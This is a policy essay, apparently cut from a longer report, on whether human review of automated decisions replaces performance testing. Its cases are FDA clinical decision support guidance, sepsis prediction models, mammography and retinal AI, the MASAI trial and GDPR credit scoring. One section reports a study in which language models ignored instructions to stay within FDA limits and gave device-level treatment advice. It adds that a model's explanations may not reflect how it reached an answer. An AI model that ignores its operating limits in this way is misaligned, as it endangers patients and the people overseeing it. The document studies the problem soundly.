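The FDA took almost six years to settle on an interpretation of the law. It issued draft guidance in December 2017 and September 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The agency's slides for a webinar on *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) show that the final version dropped the 2019 draft's use of an international risk scale to sort software and its promise not to enforce the device rules against some software that still counted as a device.

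The 2022 edition of *Clinical Decision Support Software* interpreted the exemption narrowly, largely because of automation bias. The FDA reasoned that professionals are more likely to accept an answer when software shows them only one, and that in an emergency they have too little time to consider other information. It therefore decided that software was directing professionals, not supporting them, if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment or supported urgent decisions. It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a single answer, so software that produced one could not qualify for the exemption, although software that ranked the treatments for an irregular heartbeat could.

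So the FDA kept more software under its performance rules because of the weakness of human reviewers, which critics of sign-off rules also emphasise. Some of the people affected by this reading objected to it. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute and that held back new tools, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

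On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance. Its then commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They found it unusual that the agency made such large changes without first asking for public comment.

| What the software does | September 2022 | January 2026 |
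|---|---|---|
| Gives one diagnosis or treatment | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Gives a risk score for a disease | Device | The same leniency for some longer-term scores, but not for a prediction about the next 24 hours |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |

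The FDA still holds that software giving a single answer fails the statutory test, but it has chosen not to regulate many such products, a policy known as enforcement discretion. It also stopped counting urgency against software under the third condition, which concerns supporting a professional. It still counts urgency under the review condition, as it confirmed in a March webinar on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). On 29 January it reissued the guidance to delete leftover wording about urgency.

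Other, smaller edits also favoured makers. In 2022 the FDA recommended that they summarise the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendation, but it now asks for the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user. The FDA also deleted its warning that a single answer encourages automation bias, but kept its warning about urgency.

Covington points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. That judgment can depend on how well the software works. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. A poor model might recommend one drug when another would suit the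 patient better. A validation study could show how often that happens, but the FDA no longer intends to require the maker to provide one.

In several of these examples the FDA specifies that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. Doctors do not always do this well, as the trial with faulty ChatGPT suggestions showed.

In its most recent step, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August 2026 asking how it should assess, test and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. The paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports that approach but wants the FDA to make clear that it does not extend to software outside the statutory definition of a device.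 The agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include more guidance on AI, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

### Sepsis models in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them before a patient's condition is obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

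*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The area under the curve was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

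At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases. For every 1,000 stays, it raised an alert in about 181, of which 22 involved sepsis, and missed another 44 sepsis cases. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it detected. Only 7 percent of all sepsis patients had been flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

A rule that relies on doctors to review recommendations does little about the cases the software misses, because there is no recommendation to review. A doctor may still recognise sepsis herself, but that protection comes from ordinary medical care, not from her review of the software.

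Part of the gap between the two sets of results came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A premarket review could have forced a decision on the definition before hospitals bought the software. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests of the same model with results ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

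The Michigan researchers blamed the model's spread partly on "loose federal regulations" and partly on how easily it fitted into hospital records, Healthcare Innovation reports in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which used a different statistical method and could be tuned to each hospital's patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Yet the first external test of the new version across several health systems was not published until 2026. That study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems.

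The new model clearly outperformed the original on the same patients, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But when the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

Even the 60 percent figure overstates the share of sepsis patients the model caught, because the test excluded some patients for whom it had no usable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. With these patients included, the model caught about 42 percent of sepsis patients.

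Catching 60 percent of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. A single premarket study would not have replaced those local tests, so device regulation alone would have solved only part of the problem.

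Companies can put a sepsis tool through FDA review, as Prenosis did with Sepsis ImmunoScore. The agency authorised it in April 2024 through De Novo, a route for new types of device that requires the applicant to supply evidence that its product is reasonably safe and effective for its stated purpose. The authorisation undercuts the argument that nobody yet knows how to test such software, as does the 2021 study, which used the hospital's existing records.

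### Language models and the review condition

Chatbots fit the exemption badly because their output depends heavily on what the user types. A chatbot might list several possible treatments in one exchange, which could qualify as decision support, and then tell a doctor which drug to give in an emergency in the next. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; journal version 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter instructed two popular language models to stay within the FDA's conditions. Both still readily gave the kind of advice that would make them devices, across a range of scenarios. The FDA had not authorised any language model for decision support at the time. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a maker would still need to test whether they do so reliably.

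A later article, *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), makes the more basic objection that language models cannot satisfy the review condition. Doctors cannot usefully inspect the probabilities from which a model produces text, and the model's explanation of a recommendation is also generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. The model may also cite a real study that doesn't support its claim, which a doctor would discover only by reading the study.

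This is a stricter reading of "basis" than the FDA's. The agency accepts complex and proprietary software if the maker describes its general approach, data and validation, and if the professional gets enough patient information to apply her own judgment. A doctor can check a suggested drug against a guideline without knowing how the model chose it. But checking takes time, and the software becomes less useful the more often she has to do it. The objection about citations is harder to answer, because a list of sources makes a recommendation look easy to review even when the sources don't support it.

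### The case for leaving decision support alone

Doctors consult textbooks, dosage tables and colleagues without FDA review, and much of the exempt software does the same job faster. The FDA's examples include vaccination reminders, drug interaction warnings, and tools that match a patient's diagnosis to treatment guidelines. If a program only retrieves a published guideline, most of the relevant evidence is in the guideline itself, so a premarket trial of the program might add little.

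The FDA may never have had authority over some of the software that Congress exempted. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law article, notes that some of it arguably did not fit the definition of a device, or had constitutional protection as speech.

Defenders also argue that review keeps responsibility clear, since the doctor makes the decision and answers for it. This is reasonable for a drug warning that she can look up in a minute, but much less so for a risk score computed from dozens of measurements, where she could be blamed for an error she had little power to prevent (Elish's "moral crumple zone").

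Another defence was that a different federal office required disclosure. The office that certifies electronic health record systems finalised a rule in December 2023 that required their makers, from January 2025, to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied, including how they had tested them for accuracy and fairness. The rule set no minimum accuracy, though the disclosures could help a hospital choose a better product or decide what to test. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader deregulation, which makes them a weak reason to do without FDA review.

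Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, RAPS reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices.

### Did the exemption cause the missing tests?

For reference tools, the exemption mostly put existing government policy into law. The FDA's 2022 slides describe the Cures Act as building on the agency's existing digital health policies. Even without the Act, the FDA would probably have required little evidence from the maker of a vaccination reminder.

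The review condition may have preserved some performance requirements that a broader exemption would have removed. Congress could have exempted all decision support for professionals, whether or not they could check its reasoning. The condition gave the FDA a legal basis for keeping device rules for software that is used in urgent decisions or whose reasoning is poorly explained.

The exemption explains at most part of why sepsis models spread before they were tested externally. The original Epic model spread while the FDA had published only draft guidance, and the uncertainty may well have postponed testing. Duke's team, for example, had sought the exemption for Sepsis Watch. But since September 2022 the FDA has treated urgent alarms as devices that the exemption doesn't cover, and the second Epic model still reached 731 hospitals before its first external test across several health systems.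 The exemption can't easily account for that, and weak enforcement is a more likely explanation, although guidance does not bind companies and a product's status also depends on its intended use.

The 2026 revision provides better evidence that clinician review substitutes for device regulation. The FDA no longer intends to require makers of some software that gives a single answer to follow the device rules. Its reasons clearly included the government's wish to deregulate, and it could have relaxed enforcement without the Cures Act. But its examples suggest that review mattered too. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the rules apply, because a professional would not have enough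 time to review the basis of the prediction.

The programs in that comparison have the same inputs, and the FDA says it treats them differently based on whether a person has time to check the result. The comparison is imperfect because a mistake about the next 24 hours is also likely to do more harm. Still, the FDA explicitly accepts the opportunity for human review as a reason not to enforce rules that could require the maker to show how accurate its predictions are.

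## Breast and eye screening software: what was tested, and when

The Cures Act exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA regulates imaging software whether it assists a doctor or decides alone. Imaging is therefore a good place to look for offsets, since the FDA may have asked for different evidence for the two types.

### An aid for radiologists

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image so that a radiologist can look at them again. The first such product for mammograms was the ImageChecker M1000, from the Californian company R2 Technology. The FDA's approval record (1998) describes a system that marks regions of interest on routine screening mammograms. The radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, which was close to a human sign-off rule.

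The FDA asked for evidence before approving R2's ImageChecker. R2 applied in December 1997 for premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route, and received it six months later. Studies had found that the device helped radiologists detect almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*.

But the early studies took place in laboratories, where researchers measured how often the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms. A mark helps only if the radiologist believes it. CAD programs put up to four marks on the average mammogram, so radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer.

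In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. By then, Congress had required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to cover it. Medicare paid an extra $17.14 per mammogram in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The billing code specified computer analysis with "further physician review", but Medicare paid the same fee whether or not the software helped. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

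### What happened in practice

Two numbers measure how well screening works. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flags. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in everyday practice in 2007, nine years after the approval. They linked 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 centres in three states to cancer registries to find out who was diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the centres began using CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare those centres' results before and after the change.

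In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of digital mammograms, which had mostly replaced film. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women at 66 centres between 2003 and 2009.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
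|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues (seven centres, before and after) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

In Fenton's study, the fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before CAD and 4.20 after). The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it helped find.

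The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. With so few cases, the margin of error for sensitivity with CAD was 77 to 89 percent. That range includes the promised 88 percent, so the study also couldn't rule out the benefit reported in 1998.

Lehman's study is much harder to reconcile with a gain of that size. Sensitivity was slightly lower with CAD, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it. The extra false alarms had also disappeared, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore bad marks or because the software had improved. A 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, had already found a smaller loss of specificity than the 2007 study had. Specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent at centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

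CAD may even have made some radiologists miss cancers. Among the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. An earlier laboratory study had found that radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions when the software left them unmarked, which research on automation bias calls an error of omission.

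### Did the radiologist's final say delay the evidence?

Having a radiologist make the final decision probably made the laboratory evidence easier to accept. If the ImageChecker had worked alone and recalled every woman whose mammogram it marked, it would have recalled a large share of the healthy women it screened, and it is hard to imagine the FDA approving that. With a radiologist there to dismiss the false marks, the software only had to draw attention to cancers. How well radiologists would dismiss those marks, hundreds of times a week, was left for later research. The radiologist's review seems to have made up for weaker evidence about the software, though nobody knows what the FDA would have required of a version without a radiologist.

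Another explanation is that breast cancer is rare. Fenton and colleagues found about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, and calculated that a reliable study of CAD's effect on sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. A small company could hardly have arranged such a large study before selling anything.

The FDA also seems to have expected more evidence after approval. In February 1999 it approved the protocol for a follow-up study of the ImageChecker, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003* (1999), a copy of the agency's record. This is compatible with an offset, since a regulator may be more willing to wait for evidence if a doctor is checking the output in the meantime. But it means the agency had not overlooked how the device would perform in practice.

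Payment best explains how fast CAD spread. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, Fenton said its use "skyrocketed" after Congress mandated coverage, despite uncertainty about its safety and effectiveness. Adoption was low for three years after the approval and rose quickly once Medicare paid extra. Payment also helps explain why use kept growing after the disappointing study of 2007. By 2012, radiologists read 83 percent of the screening mammograms in a large group of American registries digitally with CAD. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at more than $400 million a year and saw no case for continuing to pay it.

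The radiologist's role may explain what the FDA accepted in 1998, but it explains much less of what happened afterwards. Stricter approval requirements might have kept a weak product off the market. Even after approval, Medicare could have made the extra payment depend on evidence from clinical practice while radiologists continued to read every image.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial in Europe that tested, in 31,057 women, whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it. The paper appeared ten years after the American approval, when most American radiologists were already using the technology.

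### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the disease early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR, software from the Iowa company IDx, is meant for use in family doctors' offices. A staff member photographs both eyes and, without a clinician interpreting the photographs, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist.

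In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx paid for the trial and the FDA advised on its design. Between January and July 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Existing staff with no previous experience of photographing eyes took the photographs after four hours' training.

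Each participant then had a second, more thorough set of images taken by a certified photographer. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's answer, and the software was judged against their majority verdict. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final, so IDx couldn't adjust the product to fit the results.

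The researchers had set advance targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's summary, attributes these to expected enrolment and "prespecified regulatory requirements". Among the 819 people with usable results, the software achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity after statistical adjustment. In raw numbers, it correctly identified 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others.

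The trial could succeed without showing that true sensitivity met the 85 percent target. It only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75 percent and a true specificity below 77.5 percent. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could easily be below 85. The specificity result was more secure, because the bottom of its range, 88.3 percent, was above the target.

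Another 73 people completed the procedures but had no usable result, mostly because the expert readers could not grade their images or the software rejected the photographs taken for it as too poor. Abràmoff and colleagues checked how much the missing grades could matter by assuming the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded participants. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7 percent, still enough to pass the formal test.

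In the trial in real clinics, the sensitivity of IDx-DR was ten percentage points lower than the 97 percent an almost identical version had reached on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons, including photographs taken by less expert clinic staff and a reference standard based on more of the retina. Mammography CAD had also performed better in the laboratory than in practice, but because IDx-DR was tested in clinics, the FDA learned about the drop before the product went on sale.

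#### The doctor further down the line

A human still corrects some of the software's errors. A patient it wrongly flags will see an eye specialist, who can find that nothing needs treatment, but a patient it wrongly clears goes home and may not be tested again for a year. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore call sensitivity a matter of patient safety and treat false alarms mainly as unnecessary referrals. The software missed 25 people with disease, one of whom had disease severe enough, judging from the photographs, to threaten their sight.

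The trial doesn't show how a clinician would have done with the same patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand detected 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases, judged against the same grading standard. The software's 87 percent is higher, but the earlier studies involved different patients and conditions.

#### Rules for the devices that followed

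When the FDA authorises a new type of device, it can write *special controls*, requirements that later devices of that type must also meet. The controls for retinal diagnostic software appear in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Makers must test the software under the conditions in which people will use it, and give its sensitivity, its specificity and the chance that a positive or negative result is correct, each with a margin of error. They must also measure how results vary with the operator and the camera, test whether their training programme works, and summarise the results in the labelling.

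The controls don't set a minimum score, so the FDA has to judge the targets for each product. AEYE-DS, another autonomous system for the same disease, had targets above 82 percent for sensitivity and above 87 percent for specificity, according to Innolitics (2022). These targets allow slightly more missed disease than those for IDx-DR, and fewer false alarms.

Trials in patients have continued. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. The maker of IDx-DR ran a new study at eight primary care practices in 2023 when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, and the FDA again advised on the design (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). But the FDA had cleared another update to IDx-DR in 2021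 without new clinical data. For that update, the maker relied on software checks, a usability study and the original trial (Innolitics, 2021).

### Did removing the clinician bring stricter proof?

The FDA had much better evidence about IDx-DR in its intended setting than it had about the ImageChecker in 1998. This may well be partly because the agency was stricter about software that worked without a clinician. Nobody else would look at the photographs, so someone had to show that the software's answer was good enough to act on.

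But the two decisions were twenty years apart, and the ImageChecker went through the more demanding formal route. IDx-DR was also far easier to test. About a quarter of the people in its trial had the disease, partly because the researchers sought out patients with poorly controlled diabetes. At the cancer rate in Fenton's study, finding 198 women with breast cancer would have taken about 36,000 mammograms.

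A fairer comparison uses the rules the FDA applies to both kinds of product today. In 2020 the agency moved mammography CAD to a lower device class, which ended the need for full premarket approval, and wrote special controls for it. The table summarises the main clinical evidence that the eCFR required as of August 2026 for imaging software that assists a clinician, with retinal software for comparison.

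| What the software does | What the clinician does | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious areas | Reviews the images | Readers perform better with it |
| Detects and characterises disease | Makes the diagnosis | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |
| Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Reads every scan as usual | Triage works, for example through faster review |
| Diagnoses retinal disease alone | Acts on the result | How accurate it is under the expected conditions of use |

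All four types of software also need tests of the algorithm by itself, so having a human reader doesn't exempt the maker from testing it. For the first two types, the maker must also show that readers do better with the software than without it. Human review is therefore much closer to a complement to testing than a substitute for it. The extra test also covers some of what Green found missing from government policies, which never required a trial of people using the system before it went live.

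The assistive standard is easier to meet in other ways. A program less accurate than a radiologist could pass if it catches a few cancers she misses, and she can make up for its other mistakes. The rules also allow makers to run reader studies on collected images, the kind of evidence that made early CAD look better than it was. The retinal rules explicitly cover the conditions of use and differences between operators and cameras, so they are more likely to reveal when a program performs worse in the clinic than in the laboratory.

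Triage software comes closest to an offset. By definition, it leaves every scan in the queue, and the usual reading "remains the default option for all cases". The maker has to report the software's accuracy but doesn't have to show that diagnoses improve. This requirement is sensible as long as radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as before, but the maker doesn't have to prove that they do.

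Autonomy can also give the manufacturer its own reason to want good evidence. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR takes on contractual liability that would otherwise rest with clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone. A company that expects to pay for missed disease has more to gain from knowing how often its software misses it, even if the regulator requires no further evidence.

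### MASAI: testing radiologists and AI together

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how this requirement strains the German programme, which is short of radiologists. If software could safely replace some of the second readings, each radiologist could screen more women.

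The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported mammogram screening in nearly 106,000 women, who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists as usual or analysed first by an AI system, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, much as CAD had done. At least one person read every mammogram, so the trial measured the performance of people and software together.

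The researchers checked the new method's safety before the final results were in. Among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with false positives at 1.5 percent in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and the AI group needed 44 percent less reading, as an expert panel reports in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

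Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening is better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include the cancers that screening missed. Researchers have to wait for them to appear, which is partly why the final results came out only in January 2026.

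Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI made interval cancers more than 20 percent more common. The result narrowly ruled that out. It is compatible with anything from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase, so it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

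Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

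MASAI shows that keeping a human reader doesn't prevent a strict test of the technology. It also avoided the main weakness of the CAD studies by randomizing how radiologists would read each woman's mammogram. It can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most experiments on people and generative AI also lacked an AI-only group. A health service that wanted evidence for dropping or keeping the last reader would need another trial.

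The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded MASAI. Public bodies had good reason to fund it, since the AI would do some of the work of radiologists, who are scarce. American CAD replaced nobody and brought in an extra fee, so the clinics that used it had little to gain from a trial that might find it useless. These incentives could explain the better evidence from Sweden at least as well as any difference in the rules.

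Although MASAI was a large trial, it tested only one version of the software, version 1.7 of a commercial system called Transpara. A later comparison found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under the trial's rules, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to a second radiologist, which should help, but more than half of the interval cancers would still be read by only one.

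## Credit scoring: the right to a human and the validation of scoring models

Breast cancer is so rare that a reliable test of mammography software can take hundreds of thousands of images. Loan defaults are common and lenders record every one, so they can test a credit model cheaply. Statisticians have known how to do this for decades. So if applicants for credit have no right to an accurate model, difficulty in measuring accuracy is not the reason.

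### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right as a prohibition, which a company can breach even if nobody complains.

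The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Companies that rely on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A bank can therefore comply in two ways, neither of which requires it to test its model. It can have a loan officer make each decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can automate refusals under an exception and provide a human to applicants who ask for one.

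Under recital 71 of the GDPR, companies that profile people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Recitals are part of the preamble, so they help courts interpret the law but do not bind anyone by themselves. The binding articles do require personal data to be accurate and up to date, but a bank could record every missed payment correctly and still have a model that overstates the risk of everyone under 25. A score is arguably personal data too, but it is hard to call a single prediction inaccurate, because a borrower who repays may still have had a 10 percent risk of default.

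### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

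The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

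The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the first condition was the difficult one, and that the CJEU found it met based on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use scores.

The court also worried that Article 22 could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the article would not apply to SCHUFA. The applicant might then be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

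The judgment makes a nominal sign-off much less useful. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the agency's scoring still falls under Article 22, because whether the article applies depends on how much the score influences the outcome.

It is still unclear how much influence is too much, because the CJEU set no threshold. A lender could try to avoid the ruling by treating the score as one factor among several. The judgment also concerned an agency that sold scores to other companies. The court's reasoning about circumvention seems to fit a bank that runs its own model and has its officers confirm the results, but the court did not decide that case.

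A court also can't identify a nominal reviewer just by counting how often she agrees with the model. The reviewer in the earlier worked example cut a system's errors from 500 to 395 by changing only 295 of 10,000 decisions, so she was useful even though she agreed with the system 97 percent of the time. Someone who signed everything unread would have agreed 100 percent of the time, which is not very different. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each reviewer looked at, how long she spent and what happened in the cases where she disagreed.

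SCHUFA also gave recital 71 some legal force. The CJEU held that if a national law authorises automated decisions, its safeguards must include a duty to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. The court did not specify an error rate or a testing schedule, and it applied the duty only under the exception for decisions authorised by law. A lender whose officers really make the decisions is not bound by it. This is a scope exemption in the sense used here, though a mild one because the duty is so vague.

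### Germany's demand for recognised methods

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act of 2017 already regulated scoring methods. Under section 31, a company may use a score to decide whether to enter into a contract only if the data behind it can be shown, by a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method", to be relevant to the predicted behaviour. It can't use a score based on addresses alone.

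The section applies to the use of a score whether or not a person confirms the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by hiring a reviewer. It is still a weak performance requirement, because the German legislature set no minimum accuracy. Logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating probabilities, is a scientifically recognised method, but a lender can fit it to old or unrepresentative data and get poor predictions.

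The SCHUFA case put even this rule in doubt. The Wiesbaden court questioned whether section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that member states may not add their own conditions to several of the GDPR's general grounds for processing data. The GDPR could therefore remove a national rule on scoring methods through its limits on national additions, and only indirectly through its right to a human.

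### What an explanation can reveal

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave an applicant the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant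 may see.

An explanation of this kind can reveal that an agency confused two people or used an old address, but it cannot show that the model is wrong about a whole group. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including its formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's own. With that list, the customer might have checked whether the company had treated her consistently, but not whether people with her score pay their phone bills.

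### More review, from November 2026

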